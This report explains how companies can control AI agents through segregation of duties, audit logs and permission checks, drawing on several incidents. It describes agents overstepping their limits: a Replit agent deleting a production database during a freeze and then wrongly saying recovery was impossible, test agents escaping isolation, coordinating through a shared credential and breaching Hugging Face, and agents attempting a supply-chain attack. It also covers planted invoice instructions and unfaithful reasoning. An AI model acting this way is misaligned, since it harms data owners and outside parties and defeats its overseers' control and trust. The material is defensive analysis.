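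Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance covers the tools auditors use, not the agents in the companies they audit. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists four kinds of safeguard: system design, certification, staff training and governance, and human review. It leaves the extent of each to the auditor's professional judgement.

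### When one agent prepares and another approves

Suppose one AI agent prepares each payment and another approves it. They have separate accounts, neither account holds both roles, and the ledger rejects any payment that the same account prepared and approved. This satisfies both the static and the dynamic rule. But if both agents run on the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

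Segregation of duties works among people partly because they make different mistakes and partly because a fraudster has to find an accomplice willing to take the risk. AS 2201 names collusion as a known way around internal control. Two AI agents can act together without agreeing to, because one planted instruction may mislead both. An employee who can edit both agents' prompts also controls both steps, so COSO recommends separating the right to configure an AI system from the right to approve its output.

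Several experiments have measured how well models find their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model to judge wrong answers from all six. The judging model started in a fresh session and was not told which model had written an answer. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was their own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

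Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the problems again without showing them the earlier answer. In 79% of the cases where that answer was wrong, the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer. Starting the approving agent in a new session is therefore not enough to make it independent. Asking the model a narrower question, to identify one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, worked better. This caught 24% of the errors that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct answers. For invoices, the company could ask the approving agent which account number is printed on the document, without showing it the preparer's answer, and use ordinary code to compare the two.

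More capable models aren't necessarily better at reviewing their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that models gained least from checking their own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, which was worst at finding errors in advanced mathematics when the errors were its own.

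### How far different models share errors

COSO's recommended checks include comparison across independent AI models, but even models from different companies tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may therefore share more of their errors.

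Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* models, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

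With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, though the majority opinion of such annotators also defined the correct answers. People disagree about many of these questions, so the result may not apply to comparing two amounts.

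Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with more definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted, a source of error that matters less for invoices.

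Voting is also a poor comparison for an approval step. In a vote, several weak models can overrule a good one. An approving agent can only stop a payment, so adding one can't increase the number of wrong payments, as long as the preparer doesn't become less careful. The company needs to know how often both agents are wrong together. If each is wrong about a fraction *p* of the invoices, and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong about

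*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge labels for products in online shops, gives correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With these figures and an error rate of 5%, the result for 10,000 invoices would be:

| Arrangement | Invoices that every agent gets wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent | 500 |
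| Two agents from the same family | 277 |
| Two agents from different families | 187 |
| Two agents with independent errors | 25 |

The correlations for invoices may be quite different, so a company would have to measure its own. But the table shows why a second agent can be worth having and still be much weaker than an independent check. Using a different model family prevents about a third of the double errors, while independence would prevent over 90%. Shared errors limit the second agent's value in the same way that shared causes limited the value of the solvent tank's second trip.

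Direct evidence on pairing different models as reviewers is limited. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model alone, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. The study is also a preprint, and its records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model, so being different is not enough reason to choose a second model.

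### Restoring an independent step

Ordinary code can provide a more independent check, because it doesn't interpret the text that may have misled a model. The three-way match will reject a €7,000 invoice for a €1,000 order however convincing the agent's explanation is. But the match is only as reliable as its inputs, and if the preparing agent enters the invoice, delivery note and order amounts into the ledger, it can make all three agree. The order should therefore come from the purchasing system and the delivery record from the warehouse, and the agent should not have permission to change either.

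The company should also extend its list of conflicting roles to agents. Two accounts should count as one identity if their agents run on the same model, or if the same employee can edit both prompts. The system can check this if each agent's registration records its model and the owner of its prompt. Auditors have a similar problem if their AI tool runs on the same model as the company's agent, because the tool may miss the agent's errors.

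A person can judge what the code can't, such as whether the company needed the goods, but only if she works from the original documents rather than the agent's summary. Reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied could not keep up with the output of AI tools, and a person who had to approve 200 invoices every night would soon stop reading them.

The company can make better use of Anna's time by giving her the step with the fewest decisions and the greatest potential for fraud, which is adding suppliers and changing their bank details. The company might add five suppliers a week but handle 200 invoices a night. If only Anna can make these changes, and she confirms each one by calling a number she already has on file, she needs perhaps an hour a week. The bank then refuses payments to any account that isn't on her list. Planted text could still lead both agents to pay a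 genuine supplier for something the company never needed, but it couldn't send the money to the attacker's own account.

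## Audit logs

Anna's phone calls won't stop every wrong payment. When one goes out, the company has to find out which identity sent it, for whom and on what grounds. Its main evidence is the audit log, a protected, time-ordered record of who or what took each action, when, and with what result.

### One log entry

When Maria's agent pays supplier S204, the ledger might write this entry:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T14:02:11.482Z",
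  "actor": "invoice-agent-7",
  "on_behalf_of": "maria.keller",
  "action": "payments:create",
  "object": "S204-INV4733",
  "amount": "8000.00 EUR",
  "result": "accepted",
  "correlation_id": "task-58c1"
}
```

The "actor" is the identity that made the request, and "on_behalf_of" is the person it was working for. The ledger can copy both from a delegated token. Many systems record only one of the two, and South warns that they often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it.

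The action and object fields show what the agent asked for. The time is in UTC, so no hour repeats when clocks go back in October. The result field should also cover refused requests, because 50 refusals in a minute may be the first sign of an attack. Here "accepted" means only that the ledger took the order, so the bank's answer needs its own entry.

The correlation number connects the entries. The first system to handle Maria's request creates it, and every later system copies it, so an investigator can collect all the entries for one task from the login server, the ledger and the bank connection. It doesn't show which step caused which. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore also gives each step a number and names the step that called it:

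| Step | Called by | Actor | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | `maria.keller` | Asks for S204 to be paid |
| 2 | 1 | `invoice-agent-7` | Asks another agent to verify the bank account |
| 3 | 2 | `account-checker` | Queries the bank |
| 4 | 1 | `invoice-agent-7` | Pays the invoice |

### What a shared account hides

When ten agents share one account, the actor field holds only the account's name. If somebody changes S204's bank details at 03:12, the investigator can try to narrow the search by network address or by which programs were running, but ten agents on one server may have the same address and all run through the night. If employees also know the password, she has to consider them too.

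A better log format can't repair this afterwards, because the ledger never received the missing information.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits visible. The system computes a hash of the first entry, then a hash of that hash together with the second entry, and so on:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)

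*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

Changing entry 2 changes *h*₂ and every hash after it. But the hash function is public, so an intruder can alter entry 2 and recompute the rest of the chain. The company therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach, for instance to its auditor once an hour.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a further protection in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. A trusted second machine keeps the first key and can work out all the others. An intruder who takes over at entry 1,000 finds only the current key. She can write whatever she likes from that entry onwards, but she can't work out the earlier key needed to forge entry 900. If she deletes the last 100 entries, she can't write convincing replacements,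 so the log will end abruptly.

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to the log, an auditor who holds only the latest hash has to work through all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The system hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

With four entries, an auditor who has the root can check entry 3 as follows:

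1. She computes the hash of entry 3.
2. The log gives her the hash of entry 4, and she hashes the two together.
3. The log gives her the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and she hashes it together with her result from step 2.
4. She compares the outcome with the root.

A proof for a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

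Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this into a practical log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, they put the size of a proof at 3 kilobytes, compared with the 800 megabytes a hash chain might need. Their log can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. This lets auditors check a log whose owner they don't trust, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's design protects only entries made before an intruder arrived.

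Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers started, has used such trees since 2013 to record the certificates that identify websites. Major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with evidence that its issuer submitted it to public logs, so a website's owner can search those logs for certificates she never requested. A dishonest log operator could still show her one tree and everyone else another, so observers have to compare the roots they receive.

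All these methods reveal changes made to an entry after the system has written it, but they can't show that the entry was true. If a faulty payment tool logs €8,000 but sends €80,000, every hash will be correct. The methods also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. To catch either problem, the company needs a second record from a different source, such as the bank's statement.

### The Horizon case

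British courts convicted hundreds of people based on records whose accuracy the courts could not check. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing amount from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, and the rate then rose by 766%, which would be about 52 a year.

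Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found in the Horizon Issues judgment that errors in the Horizon software could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Stephen Mason, a digital evidence specialist, cites this finding in Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the older version of Horizon, staff could insert a transaction so that it appeared to come from the branch's own counter. The actor field was then false, and no hash chain would have revealed this.

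Between 2009 and 2015, Fujitsu's logs recorded when staff with special privileges logged on and off, but not what they did in between. An investigator could therefore establish that someone had been in a position to change the accounts, but couldn't tell whether they had done so.

Fujitsu protected its stored audit files with checksums and explained this in its standard witness statements to the courts. The checksums could show that nobody had altered a file since Fujitsu stored it, but they could not detect errors that Horizon had made before then.

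Subpostmasters could not examine these files. The Post Office could order extracts from Fujitsu, up to a yearly limit in its contract with the company, but did not always do so before it blamed someone. Evidence to the public inquiry showed that the extracts could also be wrong. In 2010 Fujitsu discovered that some it had supplied listed transactions twice. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that a bug in the courts' computer system, which came to light in August 2025, had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

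### The presumption that computers work

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed dropping this requirement, and the Post Office agreed, calling it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Since 1999, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

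A defendant can challenge the presumption, but in practice she needs evidence of a fault, and the organisation accusing her holds the logs that might contain it.

The government asked for views on the rule in January 2025. On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would have let a court use computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

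Ministers worry that a strict requirement could burden ordinary trials, because almost every case now involves computers. James Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, responded by citing the government's own comparison of other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, yet courts in both countries continue to function. The amendment seems a fair compromise, because it would have added no burden to evidence that both sides accept.

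Its sponsor, Shami Chakrabarti, withdrew it, expecting the government to act through court rules and guidance to prosecutors. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, a smaller step than removing the presumption. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay, where the committee had placed this item, so the presumption remained in place after both attempts.

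The legal presumption that computers work correctly suits AI agents even less than it suited Horizon, because an agent working as its supplier intended may still write a false statement into a record. In the Lords debate, Beeban Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could argue their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. A customer whose account an agent has frozen would face the same difficulty.

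### Order records in financial markets

Financial markets have the most developed logs of automated actions, partly because the firm, the exchange and the regulator each need to reconstruct the same trade. The EU rule RTS 24 (Delegated Regulation 2017/580) specifies what exchanges must record about every order. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that was responsible for the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for executing the order. In the earlier example of 100,000 shares, the first field would identify the strategy and the second would identify the algorithm that split up the order.

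A companion rule on transaction reports requires each algorithm's identification code to be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy. A firm can't reuse a retired algorithm's identification code for a new one. If several people or algorithms contributed to a decision, the firm must use criteria set beforehand to decide which was primarily responsible. This prevents the firm from choosing whom or what to blame after a loss, but it also means that only one contributor to a joint decision is identified.

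The order of events matters as much as the names. To show that a trader used knowledge of a client's order to trade ahead of it, an investigator must know which order came first, even if the two went to different exchanges. RTS 25 therefore set limits on how far clocks could differ from UTC: 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading, and one second for voice trading. Two clocks that each meet the 100-microsecond limit can still differ from each other by 200 microseconds, so an investigator can't be sure of the order of events less than 200 microseconds apart if different clocks recorded them.

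Both rules date from 2017. Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 has replaced RTS 25, and the duty to synchronise clocks now extends to companies that publish trading data. In 2024, ESMA consulted on revising RTS 24.

US regulators needed almost five months to explain the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC then ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that follows each order in shares and options from the customer through every broker and exchange. The CAT solves the correlation problem for a whole market, although brokers' clocks are allowed to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, 500 times the EU's limit for high-frequency trading.

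The CAT's cost now threatens it. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its funding model, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings of $50 million to $70 million a year, partly by allowing the CAT to delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Investigators will therefore have fewer records to examine if misconduct is discovered more than three years after it happened.

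In April the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) opened a review of the whole CAT. The review covers whether to replace the CAT with another audit trail or have the SEC run it directly, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the securities industry's association, SIFMA, favours having the SEC run it with money from Congress. SIFMA's members would then no longer pay for the CAT through fees. SIFMA also objects to the privacy risk of collecting so many investors' trades in one place.

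### What to record about an AI agent

An investigator can often reconstruct what a payment program did from its code and its input, by running it again. An agent may do something else on the second run. The log therefore has to preserve much that a classical program's log could leave out:

| Addition | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the supplier had changed the model since the last test |
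| Instructions | What the company told the agent to do |
| Retrieved content | Whether an invoice or e-mail contained a planted instruction |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent tried, including failed attempts |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and what amount and payee the screen showed at the time |

The tools and the gateway should write these entries, and the agent should have no permission to change them. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, would also record which constraints were active for each action. An auditor could then tell whether an agent broke the €20,000 limit or acted after somebody had switched the limit off.

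*SARC* warns that when one agent gives work to others, its log should not reduce a worker agent's output to "the agent decided X", because nobody can then tell whether a person had delegated that decision. For agents that exist only briefly, a commentary in SC Media recommends logging who created the agent, what permissions it inherited, whether it started further agents and when it stopped, because the agent may no longer exist when an investigation begins.

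If an agent makes 20 calls to its model for each invoice, and each call contains 100 kilobytes of text, the full record for one invoice is 2 megabytes. That is about 8,000 times larger than the ledger's entry, which is about 250 bytes. At 200 invoices a night, the records total only about 146 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Most of each call also repeats the previous one, so the company can save space by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash.

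Privacy is the more serious problem, because the log will contain whatever the agent read, including personnel files and customers' letters. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) withheld an entire set of conversation logs because a few contained personal information that could not be anonymised without distorting the data. A log full of e-mails is also worth stealing because it may contain passwords, which the Drift attacker searched for in support cases. The company should remove credentials before writing an entry and let very few people read the full text.

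European law may also require the company to delete a person's data, and deleting an entry would break a hash chain. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. Hashing the text together with a random number prevents anyone from guessing short texts from their hashes. The company can then delete the text and the random number without affecting the chain. It loses the evidence but can still show that an entry existed.

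### How well companies can trace agents' actions

Surveys suggest that many companies' logs lack even the basic fields. SC Media cites a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which more than two-thirds of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. In a 2026 survey by the same association and Strata, which sells identity software, only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

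*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that, if the second figure is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That overstates the problem, because a company that can trace its agents everywhere except in one old system also falls outside the 28%. The paper is more convincing on the cause. An agent in the middle of a chain may drop or shorten the record of what the person approved, even if every call carries a valid identity.

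Surveys also measure what companies believe about their logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures that a company could calculate from the logs themselves. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links in the chain that she can recover. If the company draws 100 payments at random and can trace 70 back to the person who asked for them, its completeness is 70%. This is a better test than a questionnaire, and the company can run it before anything goes wrong.

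A complete log may still be too long to read. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore defines a task in which a system receives a question, such as where an account number came from, and has to find the earlier steps that answer it. If a language model does the search, an auditor should check its results against the log, because the model may overlook a step.

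Outsiders have no log of an agent's actions. If an unknown agent attacks a website, the owner sees only network traffic. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that she put a canary, a unique piece of text, where the agent will read it. The text then passes through the model supplier's systems, and the supplier can search its logs for the canary and identify the account. This requires the supplier's cooperation, and it won't work against an attacker who runs the model on their own computers.

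### Why a model's reasons are weaker evidence

An agent can also explain its own actions, but the explanation may be false. Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made to an air-handling system. An investigator should therefore check the record of tool calls first. If an agent writes, "I confirmed the new account number with the supplier before paying," the investigator can use the record to determine whether it contacted the supplier.

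The tool log can't establish why an agent acted. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to match the computation that led to the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions that included hints about the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator still can't tell from a single explanation whether it is accurate.

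The reasoning is still worth saving as a lead. If the agent's notes mention an "urgent change of bank details", the investigator knows which document to look for. She can then test her suspicion in a copy of the system that isn't connected to the bank, running the task 20 times with the suspicious text in the invoice and 20 times without it. If the agent pays the wrong account in 18 of the runs with the text and none of the runs without it, she has good evidence that the text was the cause, whatever the agent wrote. She can run this test only if the company kept the original invoice and the model's supplier still offers the same version.

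## How these controls have worked on AI agents

Since July 2025, several organisations have published accounts of what went wrong when their agents acted outside their limits. Each organisation had an interest in how the incident was described, but the accounts do identify which controls were in place and which were missing.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's AI agent writes apps from customers' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with it. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

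Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Companies usually enforce a freeze by setting their pipeline to block changes. Lemkin could only type the rule into his conversation with the agent, which he did eleven times in capital letters. The agent still had permission to delete data throughout, so the freeze depended on the agent following his instructions.

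Programmers have long kept a development database for experiments separate from the production database. Replit lacked this control and used one database for both, which Lemkin had not realised. With separate databases, the same command would have deleted only some sample records.

Rollback, the corrective control, worked. But the agent had told Lemkin that it wouldn't, and he nearly gave up on data he could recover. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. A company that gives an agent access to its data needs recovery instructions that a person can follow without asking the agent.

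Replit announced separate databases within days. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read production data through a copy but can't change it directly. It can still affect production when a customer publishes a new version of an app, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the structure of the database, which may include removing a column. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the customer's approval, so the customer makes one decision before data could be lost instead of checking every command. Some older apps may still use one database for both development and production.

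### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. They said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

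Amazon replied that user error, a misconfigured role, was the cause, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false.

The two accounts of the December outage can be reconciled. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. The engineer therefore had more access than the principle of least privilege allows, and so did the agent. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but its users configure which actions it can take.

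An excessive permission is dangerous whoever holds it, as Amazon says, but it is more dangerous with an agent than with a script, because a script uses only the permissions its code calls for, while an agent may use any it holds. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if they are no more common, the risk also depends on how much damage a mistake can do, which depends on the permissions.

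Amazon's main remedy was mandatory peer review for access to production, which is segregation of duties. The outage did little damage. It affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Cloud companies run their regions separately so that a fault in one doesn't spread, and this works whether a person or an AI agent causes the fault.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

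Unlike Replit and Amazon, which lacked basic controls, OpenAI had several, but its agents got past them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

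The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published the same day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The test environment had no direct internet connection, and its network controls blocked at least one attempt to reach the internet. But the agents were allowed to use a shared service that supplied software packages. That service had its own internet access and contained flaws that nobody had reported, so it became a confused deputy. A company can't repair flaws it doesn't know about, so it can only guard against them by putting another barrier behind the first.

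Credentials were a weakness both in OpenAI's test runs and on the internet. Many of the test runs used the same credential for the package service, and agents that should have worked alone used it to leave one another messages. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the credential let them write where others could read. OpenAI later withdrew it from new runs, but by then the agents had learned to cooperate, and they found another channel. On the internet, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and all 14 still worked.

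OpenAI also had monitoring, which raised the alarm several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp what the messages meant |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to the test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it |
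| 5 July | The package service had broken down, and staff found that an agent had gained administrator rights | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual use of identities | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack on 20 July |

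Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In the most striking case, an alert on 27 June, staff correctly identified the source two weeks before the break-in but let the run continue. As with Citigroup's unread warnings, the alarm worked but did not lead to action.

OpenAI has since changed the default so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the old rule of fail-safe defaults to on-call staff, who no longer need proof of danger to stop a run.

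OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after it already understood the incident, so it probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

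### The AI Security Institute's runs

In the same month, ordinary network monitoring caught a different group of agents during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

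Its staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, or left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

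In the most serious case, according to AISI's technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an agent created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a software supply chain attack. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Ten out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a rate for agents in ordinary use, so a company whose agents answer e-mails with the filters on can't use it to estimate its own risk. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most the models could do. Some prompts were misconfigured. AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do, which Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists among five possible contributing factors. Civil Service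 World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

The agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they ran. But a sandbox with an open internet connection helps protect the testers' computers and does very little to protect anyone else. In some runs the agent exceeded its instructions even though it could have completed the task as intended, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behaviour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow this evaluation live. According to its technical paper, the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the data transfers revealed it.

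An ordinary control would have been a list of permitted destinations. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says he lets his agents reach only specific targets rather than the whole internet. AISI could not have used a short list without changing what it was measuring, but most companies don't have that problem.

### Asking a person before each action

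All of these agents acted without a person confirming each step. Many coding agents do ask for confirmation by default before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests.

Like the Polish clerks who rarely overruled their program, people may be reading the requests and finding most of them harmless. Either way, they get little practice at refusing. If a developer sees 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about every ten days, after approving about 930 others, and it will look much like the rest.

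Experienced users rely less on permission requests. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving steps beforehand to watching and stepping in. This works for code on a developer's own computer, where she can undo a bad edit, but it would not work for a payment, because the money has gone by the time she interrupts.

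Developers now offer several ways to make agents ask for permission less often. The simplest is to confine the agent so that most of its actions can do no harm. Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. The remaining requests are for actions that reach outside the sandbox, which are the ones worth a person's attention.

A second model can also approve or block actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions before they run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither those explanations nor an instruction planted in a document can easily sway it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That may well be better than a tired person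 who approves everything, but it would be a poor safeguard on its own for a production database. The classifier is a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's errors, as reviewers from the same model family tend to. Anthropic doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

Zhou and Zhang describe research on making the requests more useful. A system called Janus first applies the user's standing rules, then passes anything the rules don't settle to an assistant program, which can ask the user. For the payment company, the rules might allow reading an invoice, require asking the user before a first payment to a supplier, and forbid any change to bank details.

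Other researchers try to close the gap between what a person approves and what the agent can do. In SUDP, another system in the survey, the user approves a standardised description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. An approval can also go out of date. If Maria approves a message to a supplier's contact, and the contact leaves the supplier before the agent sends it, the system should ask Maria again.

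### What official guidance reuses

Most official advice on agents begins with controls that already exist. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and explains how to apply them to a particular kind of system. Two of the overlays concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. They complement NIST's project on agent identity, which covers only one part of the catalogue.

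The table below shows how such an adaptation might work for the payment agent. The first column lists real controls from the catalogue, and the last column is an example, not NIST's text.

| Control in SP 800-53 | What it usually covers | What it would also have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Accounts and programs | The tools and data for each task |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Programs and settings | Prompts, model versions and connected tools |
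| AU-3, content of audit records | The event, time, source and result | The text the agent retrieved, and whom it acted for |
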